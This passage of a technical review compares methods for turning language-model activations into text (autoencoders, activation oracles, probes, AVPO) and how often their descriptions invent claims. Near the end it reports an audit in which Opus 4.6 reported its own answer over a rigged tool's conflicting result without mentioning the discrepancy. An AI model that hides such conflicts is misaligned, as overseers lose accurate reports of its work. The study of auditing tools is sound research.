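Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, independently developed much the same method and did compare it with probes. The descriptions were up to 128 tokens long and covered activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. Activations rebuilt from them had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals.

As a sanity check, Chalnev described each of 1,000 activations, rebuilt a vector from each description, and looked for the nearest original activation. This was the correct one 95.7% of the time. For six classification tasks, GPT-5 answered a yes/no question using the description, while a linear probe classified the activation itself. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for the activation at the last token and then for the average over all tokens.

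| Task | Probe, last token | Description, last token | Probe, average | Description, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 88.5 | 72.5 | 87.0 | 79.5 |
| Gender in biographies | 81.0 | 61.3 | 96.2 | 70.8 |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| Past tense or other | 97.5 | 94.5 | 98.5 | 91.2 |
| Singular or plural | 96.2 | 88.5 | 96.7 | 63.4 |
| Language | 99.5 | 50.7 | 99.2 | 54.8 |
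| Language, after multilingual training | 99.5 | 78.5 | 99.2 | 85.5 |

The probe outperformed the descriptions in every comparison. Descriptions can do well at retrieval and poorly at classification, because picking one activation out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, and a description can supply ten bits about the subject and the last few words without including the one bit for sentiment. The results in the table partly fit this explanation. Descriptions score less than 3 points below the probe on whether a story is about sport, a question of topic, and 16 points below it on sentiment.

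The probe has the advantage of labels for the attribute, whereas the decoder writes its description without knowing what GPT-5 will be asked. An oracle that received the question directly might do better with the same activation. The failure on language also came largely from the training data, which was all in English. Even so, at least in this NLA, a description's failure to mention an attribute is very weak evidence that the activation lacks it. Chalnev concludes that anyone who knows the question in advance should train a probe.

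### Intermediate steps in a calculation

Earlier, an activation oracle failed to report the number Qwen3-32B was about to write, and nobody had checked whether the activation contained that number. Chalnev ran that check on Qwen3-8B. The model read expressions such as "4 * 7 = ", and the decoder described the activation at the final space.

| Answer | Description gives the exact answer | Description contains its first digit |
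|---|---|---|
| One digit | 46% | 52% |
| Two digits | 0% | 52% |
| Three digits | 0% | 24% |

Each row covers 50 expressions. The decoder mostly wrote numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15 whatever the sum, so some of the first-digit matches are probably luck. A linear probe at the same position got the first digit right every time for two-digit answers. Chalnev concludes that the activation holds the information and the decoder doesn't extract it. That is convincing if the probe was tested on expressions that weren't in its training set.

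A forum post tested for longer chains of silent reasoning using the released NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The target models had to answer about 900 competition maths problems immediately, with no written working. One problem was to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description of Gemma's activation just before it answered included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2.

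Text inversion could also produce such a description, even though it looks like a record of the calculation. Wrong answers are a better test, because the steps that led to them are harder to invent. Only two of 763 descriptions written before a wrong answer pointed reasonably clearly to a particular mistake. In one, Gemma had to find the smallest $n$ for which $2^n+1$ and $2^n-1$ are both composite, and answered 561. The description mentioned pseudoprimes, composite numbers that pass a test for primes, and 561 is a well-known example. But Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake without the description.

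Reconstruction was also poor on these problems. For 29 of 39 easier problems that Qwen solved, a single fixed vector was closer to the activation than the NLA's reconstruction was. Much of the error was a shift common to all the problems, and after correcting for it, most reconstructions were closer to the activation than the fixed vector was. An FVE of 0.7 on web text evidently doesn't carry over to every kind of input.

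A probe would also make this test more informative. Researchers could write many versions of one problem with different numbers, fit a probe to an intermediate value that differs from the answer, and check whether descriptions mention that value when the probe can decode it.

### Descriptions with one false claim

A description can identify its activation without showing which of two similar statements about the activation is true. Denamganaï calls the first ability identification and the second discrimination, and points out that NLA training rewards only identification. The loss compares a reconstruction with one activation and never compares a true description with a false one.

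The experiment used the Qwen2.5-7B NLA and activations from near the end of real chatbot conversations. Ideally a person would read the NLA's description and choose between rival accounts of the activation. Denamganaï let the rebuilding model do this instead. It turned each candidate description $c$ into a vector, and the candidate with the higher score won:

$$s(c)=\cos\big(R(c),h\big)$$

This should favour the NLA, since the rebuilding model was trained on the describing model's language and the score uses the real activation, which a human reader never sees. Another language model wrote the rival descriptions by changing one claim and almost nothing else. In one case, it changed "trademark" to "copyright" in a description that made nine claims.

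| Rival to the original description | Original wins | Average increase in angle to the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of another conversation | 100% (320 of 320) | 23.86° |
| One claim changed | 60.2% | 0.06° |
| One word swapped mechanically | 48.0% to 50.9% | 0.05° |

The 60.2% comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the data are compatible with both guessing and a modest ability to detect false claims. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the angle by 1.78° on average, about thirty times as much as a false claim did, so a reworded true description gives a worse reconstruction on average than a false one in the original wording.

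The geometry explains why one false claim costs so little. The reconstruction already misses the activation by about 22°, and changing one word moves it by about 1.6°, in a direction almost at right angles to the existing error. If the angle were exactly 90°, the new error $\theta$ would satisfy

$$\cos\theta=\cos 22^\circ\cos 1.6^\circ$$

which gives about 22.06°. The change is nearly invisible next to the error that was there before.

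Denamganaï's design may make the NLA look worse than it is, because it assumes that the original description is true, and NLA descriptions often contain false details. If "trademark" was already wrong, there is no reason to expect it to give a better reconstruction than "copyright". Suppose that half of the edited claims were already false and that the rebuilding model guesses on those. An overall success rate of about 60% would then mean a rate of about 70% on the rest, since $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.70\approx0.60$. Checking the original claims against the conversations and dropping the false ones would settle this.

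The single-token activation may also not encode whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright, and Denamganaï did not fit a probe to check. The result therefore shows that the rebuilding model's score is a poor test of individual claims, but not that the describing model missed information a probe could have read from the activation.

Denamganaï did fit a different probe, to the rebuilding model's output. The probe separated original descriptions from cosmetically altered ones with a score of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for cosine similarity. The cosmetic changes reword a description without changing its meaning, so the probe may have learned to recognise the describing model's phrasing. The reconstruction might also hold a signal about truth that cosine similarity doesn't capture, but nobody has yet tested the probe on rival descriptions that contain a false claim.

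### Naming a state and explaining it

The rival explanations above contain false claims about the conversation. Claims about what the target model is doing with an activation are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction doesn't test these claims at all. Their argument is conceptual and rests on examples.

One example is an activation that occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". A description might list these words and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the claim about softening bad news doesn't lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the rebuilt vector. In another example,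 "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first helps explain how a model gets from a question about Dallas to the answer "Austin". Šekrst and Geld concede that a real rebuilding model would not treat the two phrases identically.

They prefer tests that change the activation and observe what the target model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran some of these. In one, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The result might show only that the added vector promotes the word "mouse". In a second test, the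 prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, even though neither word names a number.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the second result links the activation to the model's choice, but not that it reveals a belief. The same change could occur if the activation encoded the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of output. They also note that the evidence comes from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score.

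Their argument is strongest for a single description. Over a whole training run, the rebuilding model learns what each phrase means from how the describing model uses it. If "softening bad news" appeared only when the target model was doing that, using the phrase elsewhere would make the reconstruction worse. But a false phrase used just as consistently would work equally well, so training does not push the describing model to replace it with a true one.

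### Starting from false explanations

In an experiment that Denamganaï describes, Zhang and Turner trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the warm start. One learned from Claude's usual guesses, and the other from statements Claude had deliberately made false. A language model then judged what share of each NLA's claims were true of the text.

| Warm start | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after | Final FVE |
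|---|---|---|---|
| Usual guesses | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False statements | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

Reinforcement learning barely corrected the false start, and it made the ordinary NLA less truthful. The two NLAs ended with almost equal FVEs, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Someone choosing between them by FVE would have had almost no warning that over 99% of the worse one's claims were implausible.

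Part of the explanation is that Claude still nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly in its false statements. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, the one about the last token, it reached an FVE of 0.67. A few correct words about the end of the text may therefore account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. The false details may also help if they vary consistently with the text, like the reviews about boxing.

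Training removes text that carries no information about the activation. When Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start example, the NLA dropped it within 100 steps. A fixed sentence takes up space without helping to reconstruct the activation, whereas a false statement that changes with the activation can still help. These results come from one small model and 20,000 documents, and larger NLAs may behave differently.

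Denamganaï also reports Anurin's finding that a rebuilding model made for one language model can use descriptions written for another's activations. The switch worsens reconstruction by about 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Descriptions that transfer this well must consist largely of facts about the passage both language models read, which a text-only reader could supply. Anurin also found that reinforcement learning raised the FVE, but the descriptions' success at revealing behaviours deliberately trained into the target model fell or fluctuated. The NLA with the highest FVE may therefore not be the most useful for auditing a model.

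## How false statements in decoder output are caught

In one test from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Qwen3-32B was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle when some are identical. The activation oracle reported that the model was considering "the different arrangements of the letters in the word 'BANANA'". Another problem was about how many ice cubes would be left in a frying pan, and the oracle's output mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens.

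The first error is partly right. Counting the arrangements of the letters in BANANA is a common textbook exercise, and it needs the same correction for repeated items as the plates problem. The oracle probably extracted the type of problem and then supplied a familiar example of it. Someone who hadn't seen the problem could easily believe the answer, because it is specific and roughly on topic.

### Why vagueness and invention trade off

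Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle 77 questions about 33 chains of reasoning, on subjects from geometry to physics. A Claude Opus judge classed 38 of the answers (49.4%) as vague or generic. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations. This is true of so many maths problems that no check could show it to be false, but it gives the reader almost no information.

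A decoder that can't extract the details has to be either vague or wrong. Suppose a marking scheme gives one point for a correct specific answer and none for a vague one, and takes away $c$ points for a false one. If a specific answer would be right with probability $p$, it is worth giving only when

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1 for inventing a detail, the decoder should be specific whenever its probability $p$ of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 4, the threshold is 80%. Raising the penalty makes answers vaguer, and rewarding specificity makes the decoder invent more. To reduce both faults at once, the decoder has to extract more information from the activation, which raises $p$.

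When Bauer and colleagues replaced the LatentQA training questions with their own, the oracle's answers became more specific, and at first the judge counted more hallucinations. They attribute the increase to the extra specificity, since a judge can only mark a detail as false if the oracle gives one. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of specificity.

### Comparing claims with the input

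Researchers usually have the text that the target model read, so they can compare a decoder's claims with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for their Opus 4.6 autoencoder, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to split each description into claims, grade how specific each claim was and judge whether the text supported it. Claims about a passage's theme, such as records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were right more often than claims that named a person or quoted a phrase. Most of the false claims were still related to the text, as the BANANA answer was.

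The judge is not always right. For example, it rejected a claim that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". That is the Korean name of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, so the claim was correct if the passage cited the Annals in English.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, ran a larger comparison on the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Their judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were contradicted or unsupported. The judge had to quote evidence from the source before it could label a claim as supported. This rule may count against claims about style or genre, because no single phrase proves them. Even so, the 93% figure, which is for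 Qwen2.5-7B, is consistent with Zhang and Turner's result for their own autoencoder for that model, where their judge found 7.6% of claims plausible.

The descriptions were still useful. A second judge, which saw only the description, answered questions about the source's topic, sentiment, grammar and so on with 79% to 86% accuracy, and picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One example suggests how a description can contain false details and still be useful. The source gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives it as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are false, but a reader still learns that the text reveals someone's real name, and the last two share letters with the correct one.

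A claim that is false about the input text can still reflect what the activation contains. A model that reads about Korean politics in 1519 may well represent King Jungjong, who reigned at the time, even if the text never names him. A decoder's claim that the text mentions Jungjong would then be false, but the decoder would not have made him up. A decoder can also guess a detail that is true of the text but missing from the activation.

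The comparison also can't test claims about what the target model is doing. Lek and colleagues told their judge to leave out claims about hidden computation and predictions about later text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues analyzed only claims about the input. The rates above therefore don't measure how often a decoder is wrong when it reports, for instance, that a model is unsure of its answer.

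### Asking the decoder again

Some checks need no source text because they test only whether a decoder gives consistent answers. One is to sample several answers to the same question about the same activations and keep an answer only if most samples agree. Bauer and colleagues tried this on models that hide a secret word. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten samples and required at least eight to agree, the answers they kept were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of the items had an answer that met this threshold.

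Out of 1,000 items, the filter would keep 194, with about 183 right and 11 wrong. Taking a single answer for every item would have given 466 right answers, so the filter removes nearly all the errors but loses about 283 correct answers. That tradeoff suits an auditor who will act on each answer more than someone who wants a list of leads.

The filter measures how consistent the decoder is. If each sample gives a particular answer with probability $p$, the chance that at least eight of ten samples give it is

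$$\sum_{m=8}^{10}\binom{10}{m}p^m(1-p)^{10-m}$$

This is about 5% when $p$ is 0.5 and 93% when $p$ is 0.9, whether or not the answer is true. Agreement is a good sign of truth for secret words, probably because wrong guesses are spread over many possible words. It would not have helped with the arithmetic problems described earlier, where the oracle answered "the number 10" for every sum, or with an oracle that answers "No" to every question. With longer answers, someone also has to decide whether two differently worded answers agree.

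Rewording the question can expose some of these fixed habits. On the same arithmetic problems, a second wording usually produced 12 instead of 10, so even a user who didn't know the sum could have told that at least one answer was wrong. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their describing models to answer questions, simple rewordings shifted the evaluation scores by about 10% in either direction. In their example, the first question is why the assistant gave an answer, and the second is whether it did so out of ethical concern. The second question contains a possible answer, so part of the shift may come from that hint. A decoder that gives the same answer to both wordings may still be wrong, because it may be relying on the same mistaken guess each time.

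They found made-up claims harder to recognise in the answers of question-answering decoders than in free descriptions, because a decoder can build a plausible story around the question. When asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, one of these decoders confidently explained the assistant's behaviour with an unrelated theory about memorable brand names.

A user can check an autoencoder's claims by running it on neighbouring tokens, since it takes no question that could be reworded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim in the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. In practice, the researchers give more weight to a specific claim if it recurs.

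This result may be confounded by how specific the claims are. Claims about the theme are true more often than specific claims, and they are also more likely to recur because ten consecutive tokens share a theme. Selecting claims that recur may therefore favour general claims as much as true ones. Comparing claims of equal specificity would show how much recurrence helps identify true ones. False claims may also recur, because neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text, and if one leads the decoder to name the wrong king, the next may too. A true claim about something brief, such as the moment a model detects a mistake, may appear in only one description.

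### Deleting a claim

An autoencoder's rebuilding model provides another check. One can delete a claim $k$ from the description $z$ and measure how much the squared error grows:

$$\Delta_k=\lVert h-R(z\setminus k)\rVert^2-\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

A true claim should help the reconstruction, so deleting it should increase the error. In the earlier example with three entries, the activation for an unfavourable film review in the past tense was $(3,-1,1)$. The description "An unfavourable passage about a film" gave an error of 1, and deleting "unfavourable" would raise it to 2. If the description had wrongly said "favourable", the error would have been 5, and deleting the word would have lowered it to 2.

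Real descriptions follow this pattern only loosely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were noisy, and they call the rebuilding model a weak verifier of single claims. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. This is a serious limitation, because readers are likely to believe the related falsehoods. For example, "Scott Gellell" may help to rebuild an activation that encodes "Grizzell", so the check would tend to keep it.

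Redundancy causes the opposite error, making true claims look false. If a description mentions both a film and a cinema, deleting either word may change the reconstruction very little, even though both are true. Deleting them together would avoid this, but a description with nine claims has 511 possible combinations to delete.

### Agreement with sparse autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared descriptions with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the same activation. The two generally agreed well, even though the descriptions made many false claims about the text. This is probably because features tend to capture broad concepts. A feature for Korean history, for example, supports a false claim about a particular king as well as it supports a true one about the Joseon dynasty.

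The check is therefore better at catching a wrong subject than a wrong detail. It would probably have caught the hens and the fish, but it might have accepted BANANA if the activation had a feature for permutations. A missing feature is only weak evidence against a claim, because sparse autoencoders don't capture everything in an activation. But the check uses the activation itself, so it can support a claim about something the text never mentions.

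### Swapping in another activation

If a claim comes from the activation, a different activation should make it less likely. For a decoder that answers a question $q$, one can measure this by comparing the probability of claim $k$ under the original activation $h$ with its probability under $n$ others:

$$\log P(k\mid q,h)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(k\mid q,h_i')$$

Testing the details of a claim requires replacement activations from similar texts, because activations from distant texts test only its theme. If the oracle received activations from a history text, it would rarely mention BANANA, so the claim would pass. With activations from other permutation problems, it might mention BANANA just as often, which would show that the word conveys only the type of problem.

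In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) applied this check to Concept Lens, a related method that ranks candidate phrases instead of writing free text. To get a vector for a phrase such as "black hole", they have the model read a prompt that tells it to remember the phrase and then states that Paris is the capital of France. The activations at these later words contain some information about the phrase, which they isolate by subtracting the usual background and averaging the results. They then score the phrase by how closely its vector's expected effect on the final layer matches that of the activation being read.

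One test kept the candidates and their vectors fixed and replaced only the activation, using one from a paired prompt that called for a different concept. The ranking shifted towards that concept, so it can't depend only on how plausible each phrase sounds. In another example, the same words appeared in a sarcastic and a sincere context, and "humour or irony" ranked 3rd for the sarcastic context and 4,930th for the sincere one.

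Text inversion or wrong answers that change with the activation are enough to pass this test, as in the AObench test with identical tokens. Gong and colleagues therefore also tested whether the concepts affect the model's answers by removing one concept's direction from the activations and adding its partner's. Across five models and two versions of the method, the partner's answer then appeared among the model's ten most likely answers in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% for random directions. This is better evidence about the model's processing than a change in the ranking, although it tests the concept's vector rather than a sentence about the concept.

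Concept Lens could also check a free-text decoder's claims. Its main weakness is finding the right candidate concept, which the decoder's claim would supply. On 2,400 prompts for each model, the intended concept reached the top ten in 23% to 62% of cases when the method had to propose it, and in 80% to 99% when Gong and colleagues supplied it. But a check also has to reject false claims, so one would first need to measure how often related but wrong phrases reach the top ten, especially since the score counts success at any of several layers, which gives a wrong phrase more chances to pass.

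### From a sentence to a held-out probe

A linear probe can test a decoder's claim using labels that don't come from the decoder. For example, if an autoencoder describes a film review as reading like an advertisement, a researcher could use such a probe to check that description.

1. Turn the sentence into a yes/no attribute that two people would usually label the same way, such as "the text is mainly trying to sell the film". Fix this definition before looking at more of the decoder's output.
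2. Collect a few thousand reviews without using the decoder to choose them. Include sincere praise and criticism as well as advertisements, and balance length and stock phrases such as "must-see" between the two classes.
3. Label the reviews from their text, and check a sample by hand. If the claim is about the target model and not the text, take the labels from the model's behaviour. For "the model is about to change its answer", one could continue each run fifty times and count how often the answer changes, much as Ivanova and colleagues did to predict when a model would stop reasoning.
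4. Run the target model and save activations from the layer and position that the decoder described.
5. Split the data by film, so that no film appears in both the training and the test set. Fit the probe, and set its penalty and cut-off on part of the training set.
6. Score the probe on the test set, and compare it with a probe fitted to labels shuffled among reviews of equal length and with a classifier that reads only the text.
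7. Apply the probe to the activation that prompted the claim, which must not be in the training set. Then run the decoder on the test activations to see how often it mentions advertising when the label is positive and when it is negative.

The last step tests how the decoder uses the phrase in general, which is more informative to a user than checking one sentence. If the decoder mentions advertising in 40% of the reviews that are advertisements and 1% of the others, a mention is informative, though the lack of one means little. If the rates are 40% and 35%, the decoder probably tends to produce the phrase whether or not the review is an advertisement.

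A positive result for a single activation needs care when the attribute is rare. Suppose that 5% of reviews are advertisements, and that the probe catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. When it flags a randomly chosen review, the chance that the review is an advertisement is only

$$\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.1}\approx 0.32$$

If the decoder's claim is itself good evidence, the chance is higher, but only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

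A probe can fail even when the decoder's claim is true. The activation may hold the attribute in nonlinear form, or there may be too few labels. The definition used for labeling may also differ from the decoder's meaning, for instance if "reads like an advertisement" referred to short, punchy sentences. Fitting a small neural network to the same labels would test the first possibility. Fitting a probe with the same number of labels to an attribute that the activation certainly holds would test the second. If that probe fails too, there are probably too few labels, and the original failure is only weak evidence against the claim.

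An autoencoder may make nine claims about one token, and building a dataset to test each one would take too much work, so this check is practical only for claims that matter. In the BANANA example, reading the problem is enough to check the claim. A probe is worth the effort when a claim recurs and can't be checked against the text.

### Training decoders to invent less

These checks filter a decoder's output after it is produced, but researchers have also tried to train decoders that need less filtering. Bauer and colleagues report that their changes to oracle training raised the hallucination score on AObench, where higher is better, from 68.8% to 84.6%. They say this improvement allows for an early drop in the score caused by more specific answers, so the gain over the original oracle may be smaller. Doubling the strength at which activations enter the oracle accounts for about 6 of the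 16 points.

The hallucination score is an average of four evaluations, and only one directly measures whether answers are obviously wrong. The other three test whether the oracle can identify the subject of a problem, notice missing information and predict hidden numbers. Better arithmetic would therefore raise an oracle's hallucination score. The score for specific answers, adjusted for guessing, also rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so the oracle did not avoid errors by becoming vaguer. But its answers are still far from specific, and Bauer and colleagues say it still hallucinates often.

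Feeding activations from more tokens to the oracle reduced its hallucinations roughly in proportion. Training the oracle directly on preferred and rejected answers worked less well, partly because language-model judges could not reliably tell a good answer from a bad one.

Lek and colleagues suspected that the training objective was causing autoencoders to make unsupported claims. They retrained autoencoders with the original method and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in their Claude autoencoders. The two studies used different target models and judges, so both findings may be right. The rate in the retrained autoencoders rose by at most about 11 percentage points, to around 80%, so most of the unsupported claims must have been there before reinforcement learning began.

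Lek and colleagues also report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between reconstruction quality and an index that combines unsupported claims with writing faults. These correlations are weak evidence that one causes the other, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

They did find a gap in what the objective rewards. Let $\mu(z)$ be the average of all the activations that would lead to the description $z$, each scaled to length 1. The lowest average error that any rebuilding model can reach is then

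$$2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

so only the average matters. Suppose an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, so it earns no more reward than saying nothing.

The proposed alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the rebuilding model a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has it estimate the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description "east or west" now helps the rebuilding model, and the describing model is rewarded for it. The table gives the percentage of claims that the source contradicted or did not support.

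| Target model | Anthropic's release | Retrained, original method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions supported about as many correct answers about the source as the others did, so it did not reduce false claims just by saying less. But well over half of its claims are still unsupported. The argument about averages explains why the old reward ignored some information, but it doesn't explain why the new reward should lead to fewer invented claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may still favour unsupported wording, and that other differences between the training runs limit what they can attribute to the objective.

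These autoencoders also differ in how well their descriptions distinguish similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Lek and colleagues wrote one question for each of 658 such pairs and had a judge choose between the two answers using only a description. Without a description, the judge gave the right answer a probability of 0.5. With descriptions from late in training, the average log probability rose by 0.31 to 0.49, so the judge typically gave the right answer a probability of 0.68 to 0.82. The descriptions therefore convey a good deal about who did what, despite their false details.

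### Whether AVPO gives up claims about the model

AVPO, the inversion method from *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, rebuilds text from activations instead of describing them freely. A separate frozen model (one whose weights never change) then answers questions using only the rebuilt text. A user can read that text and see whether a wrong answer came from a bad reconstruction or from bad reasoning about a good one.

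Zhao and colleagues first train the rebuilding model to reproduce texts and then, in a stage of preference training, to favour reconstructions that score highly on

$$0.35\,G+0.35\,D+0.30\,A$$

where $G$ and $D$ measure whether the frozen model can answer a question about the gist and one about a detail, and $A$ measures the overlap in names and numbers with the source. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AVPO improved on the strongest earlier decoder by up to 17.1 points for gist and 9.3 for detail. The two figures come from different versions, the first with Qwen3-4B doing the rebuilding and the second with Llama itself.

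In a smaller experiment with one round of preference training, the gist score rose from 0.254 to 0.334, while the overlap score went from 0.232 to 0.228. The reconstructions seem to have conveyed the meaning better without recovering more of the exact details, such as names and numbers.

Zhao and colleagues also tested directly for invented content, with 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. The table gives shares of summaries. UAV is an earlier decoder that learned to rebuild text before it learned to answer questions. The last row is for a model that answers without any text.

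| Method | Invented name | Correct name | Age within two years | Correct sex | Key finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Activation oracle | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| LatentQA | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| AVPO after preference training | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
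| No text | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

AVPO rarely invents a name, but it also rarely gives the right one. The low rate of invented names seems to come from its two-stage design. If the rebuilt text contains no name, the frozen model can decline to answer, whereas the other decoders had learned to answer every question. Teaching an activation oracle to say that it doesn't know might reduce invented names about as well. Preference training can't explain AVPO's low rate, which was already 0.06 before that training and rose slightly afterwards.

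Preference training also made the method worse at identifying patients' ages and sexes. Afterwards, AVPO identified the patient's sex no more often than a model that had seen no text. The summaries describe only ten fictitious patients, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a fall from 0.96 to 0.70 is large. The reward seldom depended on a person's sex, so training did little to make the rebuilding model preserve it.

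AVPO largely gives up claims about the target model's own processing. Its training rewards the rebuilding model only for matching the source, and the frozen model sees only the rebuilt text. If the frozen model is asked why the target is about to backtrack, it can only look for a reason in that text, as any reader could. If the target has concluded that its answer is wrong but hasn't written this, a perfect reconstruction leaves it out. An imperfect one might reveal it through a change in wording, but the training treats such changes as errors.

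AVPO is most useful when someone has the activation but not the text, or wants to know how much of the text one activation preserves. Someone who already has the text can read it instead. On the patient summaries, the frozen model identified the main complaint 99% of the time from the original text and 51% of the time from AVPO's version.

The restriction comes more from the reward than from the two-stage design. Researchers could instead reward reconstructions that help the frozen model predict what the target will do next, using questions like those Bauer and colleagues wrote about the second half of a chain of thought. Training would then favor rebuilt text that includes the target's doubts and plans. But this text would no longer be a copy of the source, so comparing the two would no longer catch invented statements.

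## Model audits where no labelled answer exists

Nearly all the tests so far began with an attribute that someone had already labelled. An auditor of a new model may have only an odd transcript and no idea what caused it, and so has no labels to fit a probe to. A decoder that describes activations without being asked a question could help here, even if a probe would beat it on any question fixed in advance. This is the strongest case for decoders, and most of the evidence for it comes from Anthropic's audits of its own models before release, in which researchers read autoencoder descriptions for ideas and then checked those ideas by other means.

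### English prompts and Russian replies

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder over one such transcript. Its descriptions repeatedly described the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian. They mentioned Russian at points in the prompt before "vodka", a word that might otherwise have explained those mentions. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

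They then counted language names in the descriptions for five transcripts, each of which switched to a different language. The language of the reply appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. Because the reply's language appeared so early and with so little support in the prompt, they suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found training data of this kind.

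The discovery confirms that the faulty data existed, and a model trained on it could well learn to search for signs of a user's "real" language. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report retraining the model without the data, so the claim that the data caused this behaviour depends on how well the explanation fits.

The check also doesn't show whether the model took the user to be Russian. A count of the word "Russian" can't distinguish an activation that represents a Russian user from one that represents an upcoming reply in Russian, and the faulty data could have taught the model either. Two linear probes could help, one for the user's first language and one for the language of the reply, fitted to conversations in which the two differ. Counting how often the descriptions mention Russian when the model goes on to reply in English would also help, since the model switched to Russian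 in all five transcripts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is hard to imagine what question would have drawn the same observation from a supervised decoder. They add that an oracle asked whether the user was Russian could just guess yes, whereas an autoencoder gets no such hint. These are fair points against oracles, and the first also applies to probes. However, someone who saw only the English prompts and Russian replies might also have thought to search the training data for mismatched pairs. The autoencoder mainly helped by showing that Russian came up before anything obvious in the prompt suggested it, which made a learned habit more likely than a misread cue.

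### A tool that returned the wrong answer

In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its system prompt included an instruction to report results accurately.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. They also mentioned deception and awareness of an incorrect result, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy but not planned to deceive anyone.

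They checked the account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem. When the model produced its final answer, it attended to both the early result and the tool's result, but more strongly to the early one.

The graph therefore supports the account of how the model arrived at 491, but not the account of its motive. The case against a plan to deceive rests on the earlier descriptions not mentioning one, and autoencoder descriptions often omit things that a probe can read. A probe fitted to other transcripts, with and without a model that sets out to mislead, could have checked the earlier tokens directly for such a plan.

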